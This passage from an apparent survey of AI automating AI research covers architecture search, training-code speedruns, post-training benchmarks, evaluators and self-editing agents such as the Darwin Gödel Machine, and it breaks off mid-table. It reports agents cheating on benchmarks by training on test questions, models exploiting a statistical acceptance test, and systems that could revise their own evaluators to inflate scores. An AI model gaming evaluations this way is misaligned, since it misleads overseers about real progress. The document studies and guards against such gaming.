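Architecture search also has a random baseline. A search needs a space of possible designs, a method for picking designs from it, and a way to evaluate them with little compute. In the late 2010s, researchers published many elaborate methods for picking designs, usually from spaces that people had defined in advance.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared some of these methods with a simple baseline, random search, which picks designs at random and stops training the poor ones early. On a text benchmark, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS, a leading method that trained a second network to propose designs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On an image benchmark, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%. DARTS,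 a newer method, beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. When the random designs also shared trained parameters, random search set a new record on the text benchmark.

If random choices from a space do as well as a clever search, most of the credit belongs to whoever designed the space. Like a shadow run, a random baseline therefore shows how much success to expect without skilled selection. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers from leading conferences provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

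Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve now search by having a language model rewrite programs. A simple baseline is to ask the same model for many independent solutions and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this baseline with an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20. The baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a variant that showed the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six. On one problem, searching the original version had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After people restated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than any search had made on the original version.

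Some elaborate methods may still be useful despite these results. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the same baselines do worse than the evolutionary systems in three domains, though another simple method is competitive there. Each search method needs to be compared with a random baseline on the problem it is used for.

### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch is the best-known attempt to have AI invent architectures without a fixed space of designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The system proposes a change, writes the code, trains a small model, analyses the result and uses it in later proposals. It started from DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture, and had notes from about 100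 research papers.

| Stage | Parameters | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | – |

The best of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 benchmarks, nearly three times the lead over DeltaNet of Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues also found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they concluded that more computing power reliably yields more discoveries.

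A straight line doesn't show that the system was getting better at research, because any process with a constant success rate produces one, including random guessing. Of the system's experiments, 5.9% led to one of the 105 successful designs. Counting these designs also doesn't distinguish slight improvements on DeltaNet from large ones. The leading small models did continue to improve after the first 900 experiments, which is some evidence of real progress. But to credit the search, the researchers would need to compare it with the same language model proposing changes without any record of earlier results. They instead compared it with another evolutionary system, OpenEvolve, which produced valid designs in 8.3% of attempts, against 37.4% for ASI-Arch. This suggests that ASI-Arch is better suited to the task, but it doesn't show how much its memory of earlier experiments contributes.

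The gains were also smaller on new tests. The best finalist led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search but by only 0.25 on six others. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet overall, so a gap of half a point may not show that one architecture is better.

The comparison also didn't hold training time or memory equal. All five finalists trained more slowly than DeltaNet, which could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the same time, and they needed at least 42% more memory. Better low-level code might reduce this difference, but the system doesn't write that code. The amount of training is also uncertain, because the ASI-Evolve study reports identical scores for the finalists but gives their training data as 100 billion tokens, not 15 billion.

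People chose the problem, the starting design and the scoring formula for ASI-Arch. An AI classifier attributed 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to original invention. ASI-Arch therefore automated much of the useful work of adapting and testing known ideas, but it did not invent an architecture as important as the Transformer.

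### A gain that disappeared at scale

One finalist, AdaMultiPathGateNet, shows why testing only small models isn't enough. It beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters and passed the second round of selection at 340 million. At 1.3 billion, its advantage disappeared: it averaged 55.74 on the accuracy benchmarks used during the search, and DeltaNet averaged 55.76.

The new design won on five of the eight benchmarks but lost by 4.31 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, it would have led by 0.59 points on average. It also led by 0.19 points on the six new benchmarks. A result that depends this much on one benchmark is too uncertain to count as a discovery. Repeated training runs would show whether the loss on BoolQ was due to chance.

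Noise is one reason for a gain to vanish, since a search favours designs that got lucky in the small test. Another is that the designs may improve at different rates as they grow. In this made-up example, the old design's avoidable loss falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in size, while the new design's falls by only 17%:

| Parameters | Old design | New design | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 million | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
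| 200 million | 1.60 | 1.58 | 0.02 |
| 2 billion | 1.28 | 1.31 | −0.03 |

A researcher who tested only the first two sizes would report that the new design won both times, but the shrinking gain suggests that it may lose at the next size. Training methods have the same problem. In the ASI-Evolve study, ten AI-designed learning algorithms beat the standard one on a model with 4 billion parameters, but only three gave significant improvements in every domain tested on a model with 14 billion.

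### Changing how a model learns

AI4AI-Bench tests how well agents design training algorithms, which any architecture can use. An agent has four hours and one processor to improve the algorithm in each of ten research projects. The researchers then run the agent's code and the original code from scratch for up to twelve hours each, and a fixed evaluator that the agent can't access scores the results. A score of 0.1 means matching the original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result.

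The 290 attempts scored 0.166 on average, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of the attempts scored below 0.1, meaning they left the project worse off or produced no usable model. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only things like training time and settings, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the quantity that training minimises, and averaged 0.226. Stronger systems made this second kind of change more often, so the approach alone doesn't explain the difference in scores.

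The equal budgets make this a fairer test than most, but it still lacks a random baseline. An automatic search over training settings, given the same four hours, might match many of the 141. Five submissions have already achieved a perfect score on a project that trains a model to solve puzzles, so scores on that task can't go any higher, a limit that Avida's tasks also reached.

### Checking a claimed discovery

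Anyone judging a claim that AI has found better data or a better architecture can ask for four checks:

- **Random baseline.** Random choices should get the same search space, background knowledge and number of attempts as the AI. The comparison should be between the best result of each, or between the averages.
- **Equal compute.** The new and old versions should have the same training time on the same hardware, not just the same amount of text. The cost of the search also counts, though a laboratory can spread it over every model that uses the result.
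- **Held-out data.** The final test should use benchmarks that played no part in the search. If 100 equally good designs have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best will appear about 2.5 points better than average. With 1,000 designs, it will appear about 3.2 points better.
- **Survival at larger scale.** The gain should hold at three or more model sizes, with repeated runs to measure the noise. If it shrinks as the models grow, the laboratory should test a larger one before using the change in its next system.

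## Automation of training and evaluation

Once a laboratory has its data and architecture, it has to write fast training code, choose settings, repair failed runs and train the model further in particular skills. AI can take over much of this work because each task has a number to improve, such as training time or a test score. Those numbers come from evaluation, so flaws in the evaluation make automated training less trustworthy.

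### Faster training code

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve did this by speeding up a kernel, a small piece of code that performs one operation on the chips, by 23%, as Schmid notes in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by 1 − 1/1.23 = 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

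Anthropic's best-known result comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

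The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Suppose the code takes 52 minutes to run and Claude cuts that to one. If an engineer had already cut it to two minutes, the same final code would count as only a twofold speed-up. Frontier companies have heavily optimised their training code, so it has much less waste to remove. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up and puts more weight on the comparison between models that start from the same code. Dividing 52 by 4 also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person, because a person with more than eight hours might achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up.

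Both numbers measure how fast code runs after people have decided what to train, not how much faster AI development is going. A 1% reduction in training time frees computing power for at most about 1% more training, and it doesn't shorten the time people spend choosing goals or checking results. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and the code it improved helped train later Gemini models, so it is a real but small case of a model speeding up its successors' training.

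### The nanoGPT speedrun

A better test starts from code that people have already worked hard to improve. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to a history by METR (2026). Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas behind these four as shallow to moderate, much the same as those behind recent human records, though four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent found a problem that people had missed, which was that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

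Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early records into 19 tasks. An agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next, either without help or with hints that range from pseudocode to a short paper. The score is

share of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the next record is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes has recovered half of the speed-up. The 2025 agents struggled even with detailed hints.

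A year later, agents were beating human records. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters), its settings and the model's starting values. After about 10,000 runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents built heavily on ideas that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

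For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company cut off internet access and ran 18 models a total of 153 times. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. These are some of the results:

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
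| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The large differences between models are convincing, but the gap between the top two is less certain. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5's run also lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead, while two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart. No model found a fundamentally new method.

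METR (2026) separately studied whether agents are good value. It estimates, largely from interviews with two prolific contestants, that a 1% improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labour. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. If an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000 and nothing after that, its horizon is $2,500, because a person needs that much to gain the same 1%. The agent beats a person on a $2,000 budget but not on a $5,000 one. In METR's preliminary runs from mid-2026, the horizons were between zero and $3,000, so agents were the cheaper choice only for small improvements.

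Speedrun gains may also disappear at larger scale, since the contest uses a model with 124 million parameters. Some do carry over, though. The large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with Muon, an optimizer that a human contestant invented for the speedrun.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple program that lets anyone run this kind of search. An agent changes the training code of a small model, trains it for a few minutes, keeps the change if the prediction error falls, and repeats. In about 700 experiments, it found about 20 changes that carried over to a longer training run. Together they cut the training time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

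About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which matters little when each one takes minutes. If each experiment needed a week on a large cluster, the same success rate would be far too expensive, and the agent would need much better judgment about what to try. Fortune (2026) also notes that the agent wasn't improving its own training. The small model it improved can't do research, so its gains don't feed into the next round of experiments.

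### Training after the main run

A base model, which has only been through its main training run, predicts text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, one benchmark to improve, internet access and ten hours on a single chip. The agent must find its own data and write its own training code. The full test combines four base models with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools correctly), creative writing and health advice.

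The overall score weights each benchmark by 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score comes from the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. With these weights, the overall score also reveals the average share of the gap that an agent closes:

average share closed = (agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March 2026, at 23.2. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2.

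| System | Score | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

Progress over these eight months was fast, but part of the gap comes only from answer format. Showing a base model a few worked examples closes 24% of the gap without any training. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the base models average 8.5%, below the 25% they would get by guessing, because they often fail to answer in the required form. A model that learned only to pick a letter at random would close (25 − 8.5) / (36.2 − 8.5) = 60% of the gap on that test.

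The agents also have an easier goal than the developers did, though far less computing power. An agent needs to raise only one score, while the developers needed a model that was good at many things. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google wasn't training for that test alone. So closing the whole gap would not show that an agent could replace a post-training team.

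An agent's performance depends on how it organises its work as well as on the model behind it. Claude Code running on GLM-5.2 scored 31.7, about seven points below the other system built on that model. The other system lists strategies from the research literature and changes one part of the training at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched to a new data source or training objective in 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, which tended to keep adjusting its first approach.

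Agents can also repair their own failed runs. Rank and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours in total but started a training run that needed nearly 15. The run timed out after about six hours. Claude then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, trained successfully, and found a missing file that had stopped the finished model from loading. The model's score on a coding test rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in fees. Claude recovered well, but a quick estimate of the training time at the start would have prevented the failure.

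Developers have begun to train agents on post-training tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how to produce many such tasks. Higher scores on PostTrainBench may therefore come partly from practice on similar tasks, so a fair test of research ability needs tasks unlike those used in training.

### Writing tests and reading results

Agents write some of the tests that they and the models they train have to pass. In the run that timed out, Claude also wrote a filter to keep the benchmark's questions out of its training data. A laboratory can check the quality of an AI-written test by trying it on work with known faults. Anthropic did something similar with its automated code reviewer, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The laboratory also needs to measure the rate of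 false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug.

AI also judges work that has no single right answer. In PostTrainBench, a small OpenAI model grades the creative writing and health advice. Another language model checks for cheating, because some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained. An agent caught cheating gets only the base model's score.

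Interpreting results well is harder than producing them. In the speedrun, the same code gives a slightly different result each time, so a small gain may be due to chance. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of this noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were overrepresented among the best. In 42 of them, the agent also discovered that results vary slightly even when the random starting conditions are the same, which the company had deliberately not mentioned.

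Weaker models dropped ideas after a single bad result, or mistook bugs in their own code for flaws in the idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas once the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, much as a harmful mutation led to EQU in Avida.

### Choosing the next experiment

The most direct evidence on whether AI can choose experiments comes from Anthropic's test of next-step judgment. A Claude judge compared each model's proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

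The selection of cases makes 50% a poor benchmark for human-level judgment. Every case came just before an unhelpful detour, so almost any sensible alternative might have looked better. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time. If a tenth of all decisions were detours and the rest were good choices, a model that won 64% of the former and 20% of the latter would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% overall. It would win half only if 68% of decisions were detours. Real research also includes many ordinary decisions that belong in neither group.

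The judge is another weakness. It had access to the end of the session, but this showed only the outcome of the researcher's choice. Nobody carried out the model's proposal, so the judge had to predict whether it would have worked. A Claude judge may also favour proposals that resemble its own. The 20% result rules out a judge that always picks the model's proposal, but not one with a weaker bias towards it. A stronger test would carry out both proposals with equal computing power and have people compare the results without knowing which proposal produced them.

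The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because every model was tested on the same cases. But a newer model could score higher partly because its proposals sound more convincing to the judge.

### Fixed and revisable evaluators

Before a change goes into the next model, a person or an automated system has to judge whether it is an improvement. If people always make that judgment, the loop isn't closed, however much of the other work AI does. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external measure, usually with a person checking the outcome.

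A fixed evaluator makes progress easy to trust. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, an agent that claimed a record had to run its code eight times with random starting conditions that it couldn't choose. A program that it couldn't edit then accepted the claim only if the average error was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. Code that missed the official target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. The company added such rules after earlier models exploited the statistical test by adjusting the number of runs.

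But a fixed evaluator can no longer guide progress once scores approach its maximum. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trains in PostTrainBench already average 94% on function calling, which leaves little room to detect further gains. Someone then has to write a harder test, just as someone has to add tasks to Avida when its programs can perform all the existing ones. In a fully closed loop, AI would have to write the harder tests too.

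A system that can revise its own evaluator may improve past the limit set by the old one, or it may only learn to score well. It could make the test easier without anyone intending it, for instance by dropping questions it wrongly considers flawed. Schmid argues that true recursive self-improvement requires a harder test in each round that the system still can't cheat, and knows of no public system that achieves this.

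A laboratory can let AI improve its tests without giving up all outside control. It could keep a set of answers that experts have marked, hide them from both the model and the judge, and accept a new judge only if it marks them at least as accurately as the old one. People would have to keep adding harder answers to the set as the models improved.

### When only the internal score rises

In this made-up example, a model trains for four rounds to produce answers that an AI judge accepts, and the judge is also revised each round. The internal score is the share of answers the judge accepts. An outside test, hidden from both the model and the judge, measures the share that is correct. For simplicity, the judge accepts every correct answer.

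| Round | Outside score: correct answers | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Internal score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 24% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 32% | 92% |

The internal score overstates the laboratory's progress. It rises by 8 to 12 points every round, but half of the 12-point rise in round 1 reflects real improvement, and none of the rise in rounds 3 and 4 does. In those two rounds, the model is only getting better at writing wrong answers that the judge accepts.

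The outside test has to be large enough to reveal this. Its standard error is about 5 points with 100 questions, which could hide the difference between rounds 1 and 2, and about 1 point with 2,500. A flat outside score can also mean that the model has reached the test's maximum score or that the test doesn't cover the skill that improved. A score of 60% leaves room for improvement, so the next step is to have people read some of the answers that the judge accepted and the outside test rejected.

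The same pattern can appear without a flawed judge. In METR's speedrun study, the best scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 improved during their runs, but the agents had kept lucky results, and their final code was no faster than the starting code when METR retested it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR estimated that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

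### Models that judge themselves

*S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can improve by judging their own experience. Models practise seven text-based games under lenient rules and estimate the score each move will earn. The game calculates the true score, but the model doesn't see it. The model then plays under stricter rules with the help of its own notes, a summary of them, or further training.

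The accuracy of these judgments varied widely across 116,117 moves by seven models. The models correctly predicted whether a move would earn points 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies, but only 50% of the time in a chess-like puzzle about the positions of pieces. The high figures partly reflect how many moves earn nothing, since always predicting zero would be right 85% of the time if 85% of moves earned nothing.

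More accurate judgment didn't lead to more improvement. The correlation between a model's accuracy during practice and its gain at the next evaluation was −0.01. Noise may be part of the reason, since each evaluation had only three games. But a model can also identify a bad move without being able to find a better one. Summaries helped most when a short rule was enough, such as keeping the surface level in Tetris, and often hurt performance when success depended on the exact position.

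Training had even more uneven effects. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own judged games and tested it after each of 19 rounds. In a game about trust and betrayal, its score rose from 0 to a peak of 30 and averaged 8.7. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Its scores in three other games stayed at zero. Training a second copy on the true scores would have shown how much of the damage came from bad judgments and how much from the training method.

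### Checking an AI judge

The usual check is to compare the judge with people. As with Claude's ratings of Anthropic's automation share, the comparison has to allow for agreement by chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each approve 90% of a model's answers and agree on 88% of them. If each approved answers at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 82%, so their agreement adjusted for chance is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

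A judge's agreement with people can also decline. Training a model to score well with a judge shifts its answers toward the kinds that the judge gets wrong, which may have been rare when people first checked the judge. A laboratory should repeat the comparison on the newest model's answers, especially the highest-scoring ones. Answers can mislead people too, so for difficult work the comparison needs experts with enough time to check each answer.

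Hidden tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer, but they lose value with use. Each time a laboratory picks the version that scores best on a hidden test, it selects partly for luck on those questions. It can limit this effect by testing rarely, replacing questions and leaving the final test to an outside group.

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance. Chen and colleagues rank it first among evaluation methods and a model's unaided judgment of itself last. They observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from areas with reliable checks, such as code and mathematics. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can confirm by working through the algebra. In AI R&D, a proof could establish that a faster piece of training code computes the same result as the old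 code, but not that the resulting model gives better advice, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice.

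## Whether self-improving AI agents keep improving

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can prove this about a system built on a language model, so recent self-improving agents test each change on a benchmark instead. The changed agent can then make the next change, so researchers can see whether improvement continues over many rounds.

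### An archive of self-edited agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model stays frozen, but the agent can rewrite the harness. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

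Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising children attempt another 140.
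5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The benchmark score affects a child's future mainly through the choice of parents. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is 2.7 times as likely to pick the weaker agent, which it hasn't explored yet.

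The first agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit single lines, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score, like the harmful mutation that preceded EQU in Avida.

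Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

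The archive mattered most, because without it one bad change handicaps every later agent. Self-modification mattered less. When the first agent made every change, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that later agents were better at improving agents. They also broke their children less often. In the full system, 51% of children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made every change.

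However, the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the extra spending. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores from the version with a fixed improver would have to vary far more than that for chance to explain a gap of over 10 points.

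### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that agents good at coding tasks are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption by comparing the score used to choose parents with the best result each agent's descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA, another self-editing agent.

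A parent agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. A narrow fix can solve a few more tasks immediately but make the code harder to extend, while a better way of reading error messages might raise scores only after several more changes. Each score is also based on a small number of tasks, so some high scores are due to luck.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead rates an agent together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

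clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose that agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7. Its clade score is 27/60, or 45%. Agent B solves 10 of 20, but its children solve 12 and 14, so its clade score is 36/60, or 60%. A method that ranks agents by their own scores would choose A, whereas HGM will usually choose B.

The clade score's correlation with later success was 0.778 after Wang and colleagues excluded the results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting. This calculation gives more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the correlation falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. On Polyglot, the clade score was clearly better than SICA's by either calculation.

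All three systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and had up to 800 task attempts to improve it. HGM reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the DGM 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). With gaps of only two tasks, the order could easily change in another run, and SICA broke down before it had used half its attempts. The difference in computing time is more convincing, with HGM needing 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231, partly because HGM can stop testing a weak agent early.

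Wang and colleagues also ran HGM for 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, starting from a better agent, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so much of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Ten times as many attempts did not produce ten times as many generations, because HGM creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than the number of attempts raised to the power 0.6. This rule allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts and 220 after 8,000.

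### How far later systems got

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) extended HGM by giving the agent more evidence for each edit. An agent can compare its own behaviour across several tasks, or compare itself with an agent from another lineage that tried the same task. With a frozen open model, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. That left fewer than seven points to gain, too few to show whether the system could have kept improving.

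In the DGM, the step that proposes changes is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that step too, and the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then moved agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics solutions. The agents were still good at producing better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, not the part that does the tasks.

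This is better evidence of learning to improve than a rising score, because the skill worked on a problem other than the one it developed on. *Hyperagents* still states that the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tried a similar approach with a simulated robot and found that the agent improved from task to task. The agent also adopted one change to its improvement method, but repeated runs did not show whether that change helped.

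The clearest data on diminishing gains come from *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Five frontier models each had 24 hours, four chips and $100 worth of help from a teacher model to improve a small agent. They could change both the agent's harness and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, closed 83% of the gap between the starting agent and a reference version. But the first candidate a model submitted for scoring typically accounted for about three quarters of the run's total gain, and was the largest improvement in 25 of 28 successful runs.

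That early jump is partly due to the starting point, since the agents began with minimal harnesses and scored close to zero. Just getting them to produce valid commands could raise their scores a lot. A model could also work for hours before submitting its first candidate.

Xiao and colleagues also found that, after the first candidate, the share of candidates that set a new best fell by more than half between the earlier and later parts of a run. Chance alone can cause such a drop. If nine equally good candidates arrive in random order, the *k*th has a 1/*k* chance of being the best so far, which averages 32% for candidates two to five and 14% for six to nine. The researchers therefore shuffled the candidates within each run and counted again. In their original order, the earlier candidates set more new bests than in the shuffled runs, but the later ones did not. This suggests that the models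 were learning from feedback at first, and there is no sign that they still were later on.

This doesn't show that a self-improving agent would slow down in the same way, because the frontier model improving the small agent never changed. *CoEvoBench* is closer to the DGM's version with a fixed improver.

If a run stops early, that doesn't show that the model can't improve further. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models edited their own instructions and chose when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped after one to three rounds, writing that more changes without evidence of a problem would be dishonest. GPT-4o almost never stopped, and in one run it added material for 101 rounds. These numbers reflect when each model tends to stop, so a test of lasting improvement needs a stopping point that the experimenter sets in advance.

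### What the systems change and who checks them

The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues shows how self-modifying agents fit into the wider field:

| What the system improves | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Its behaviour in use, including its harness | 393 | 31% |
| Its weights, through training | 340 | 27% |
| Its evaluator | 318 | 25% |
| The research process | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety papers | 60 | 5% |

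The survey also sorts systems into three groups by who checks the improvements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic test judges the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, which the survey calls a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies changes with no human review. A closed loop in this sense is not enough for closure, which also requires improvements to reach the successor. Nearly all the work falls into the second group, and closed loops are rare in every category. Much of the remaining human work is choosing the goal, building the test and deciding whether to trust the result.

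The counts are approximate because only one person checked the classification, about 54 of the papers were only loosely relevant, and companies don't publish all their work. But other reviews also suggest that systems go furthest where results are easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems, of which 31 used a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found nine systems that close the whole cycle of scientific discovery. Seven rely on an automatic check, and physical experiments have confirmed the results of only one, a materials-science system from 2020.

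### A test with four arms

A rising score can come from better improvers, from building on earlier changes, or from trying many times and keeping the best result. Artificial life researchers use a shadow run to separate selection from chance, and this idea can be extended to agents. The combination of four arms below is this reference's own proposal.

| Arm | Who makes the changes | Which changes survive |
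|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The agents produced so far | Those that score well |
| Fixed improver | The first agent | Those that score well |
| Random acceptance | The agents produced so far | A random choice, at the same rate as in the full loop |
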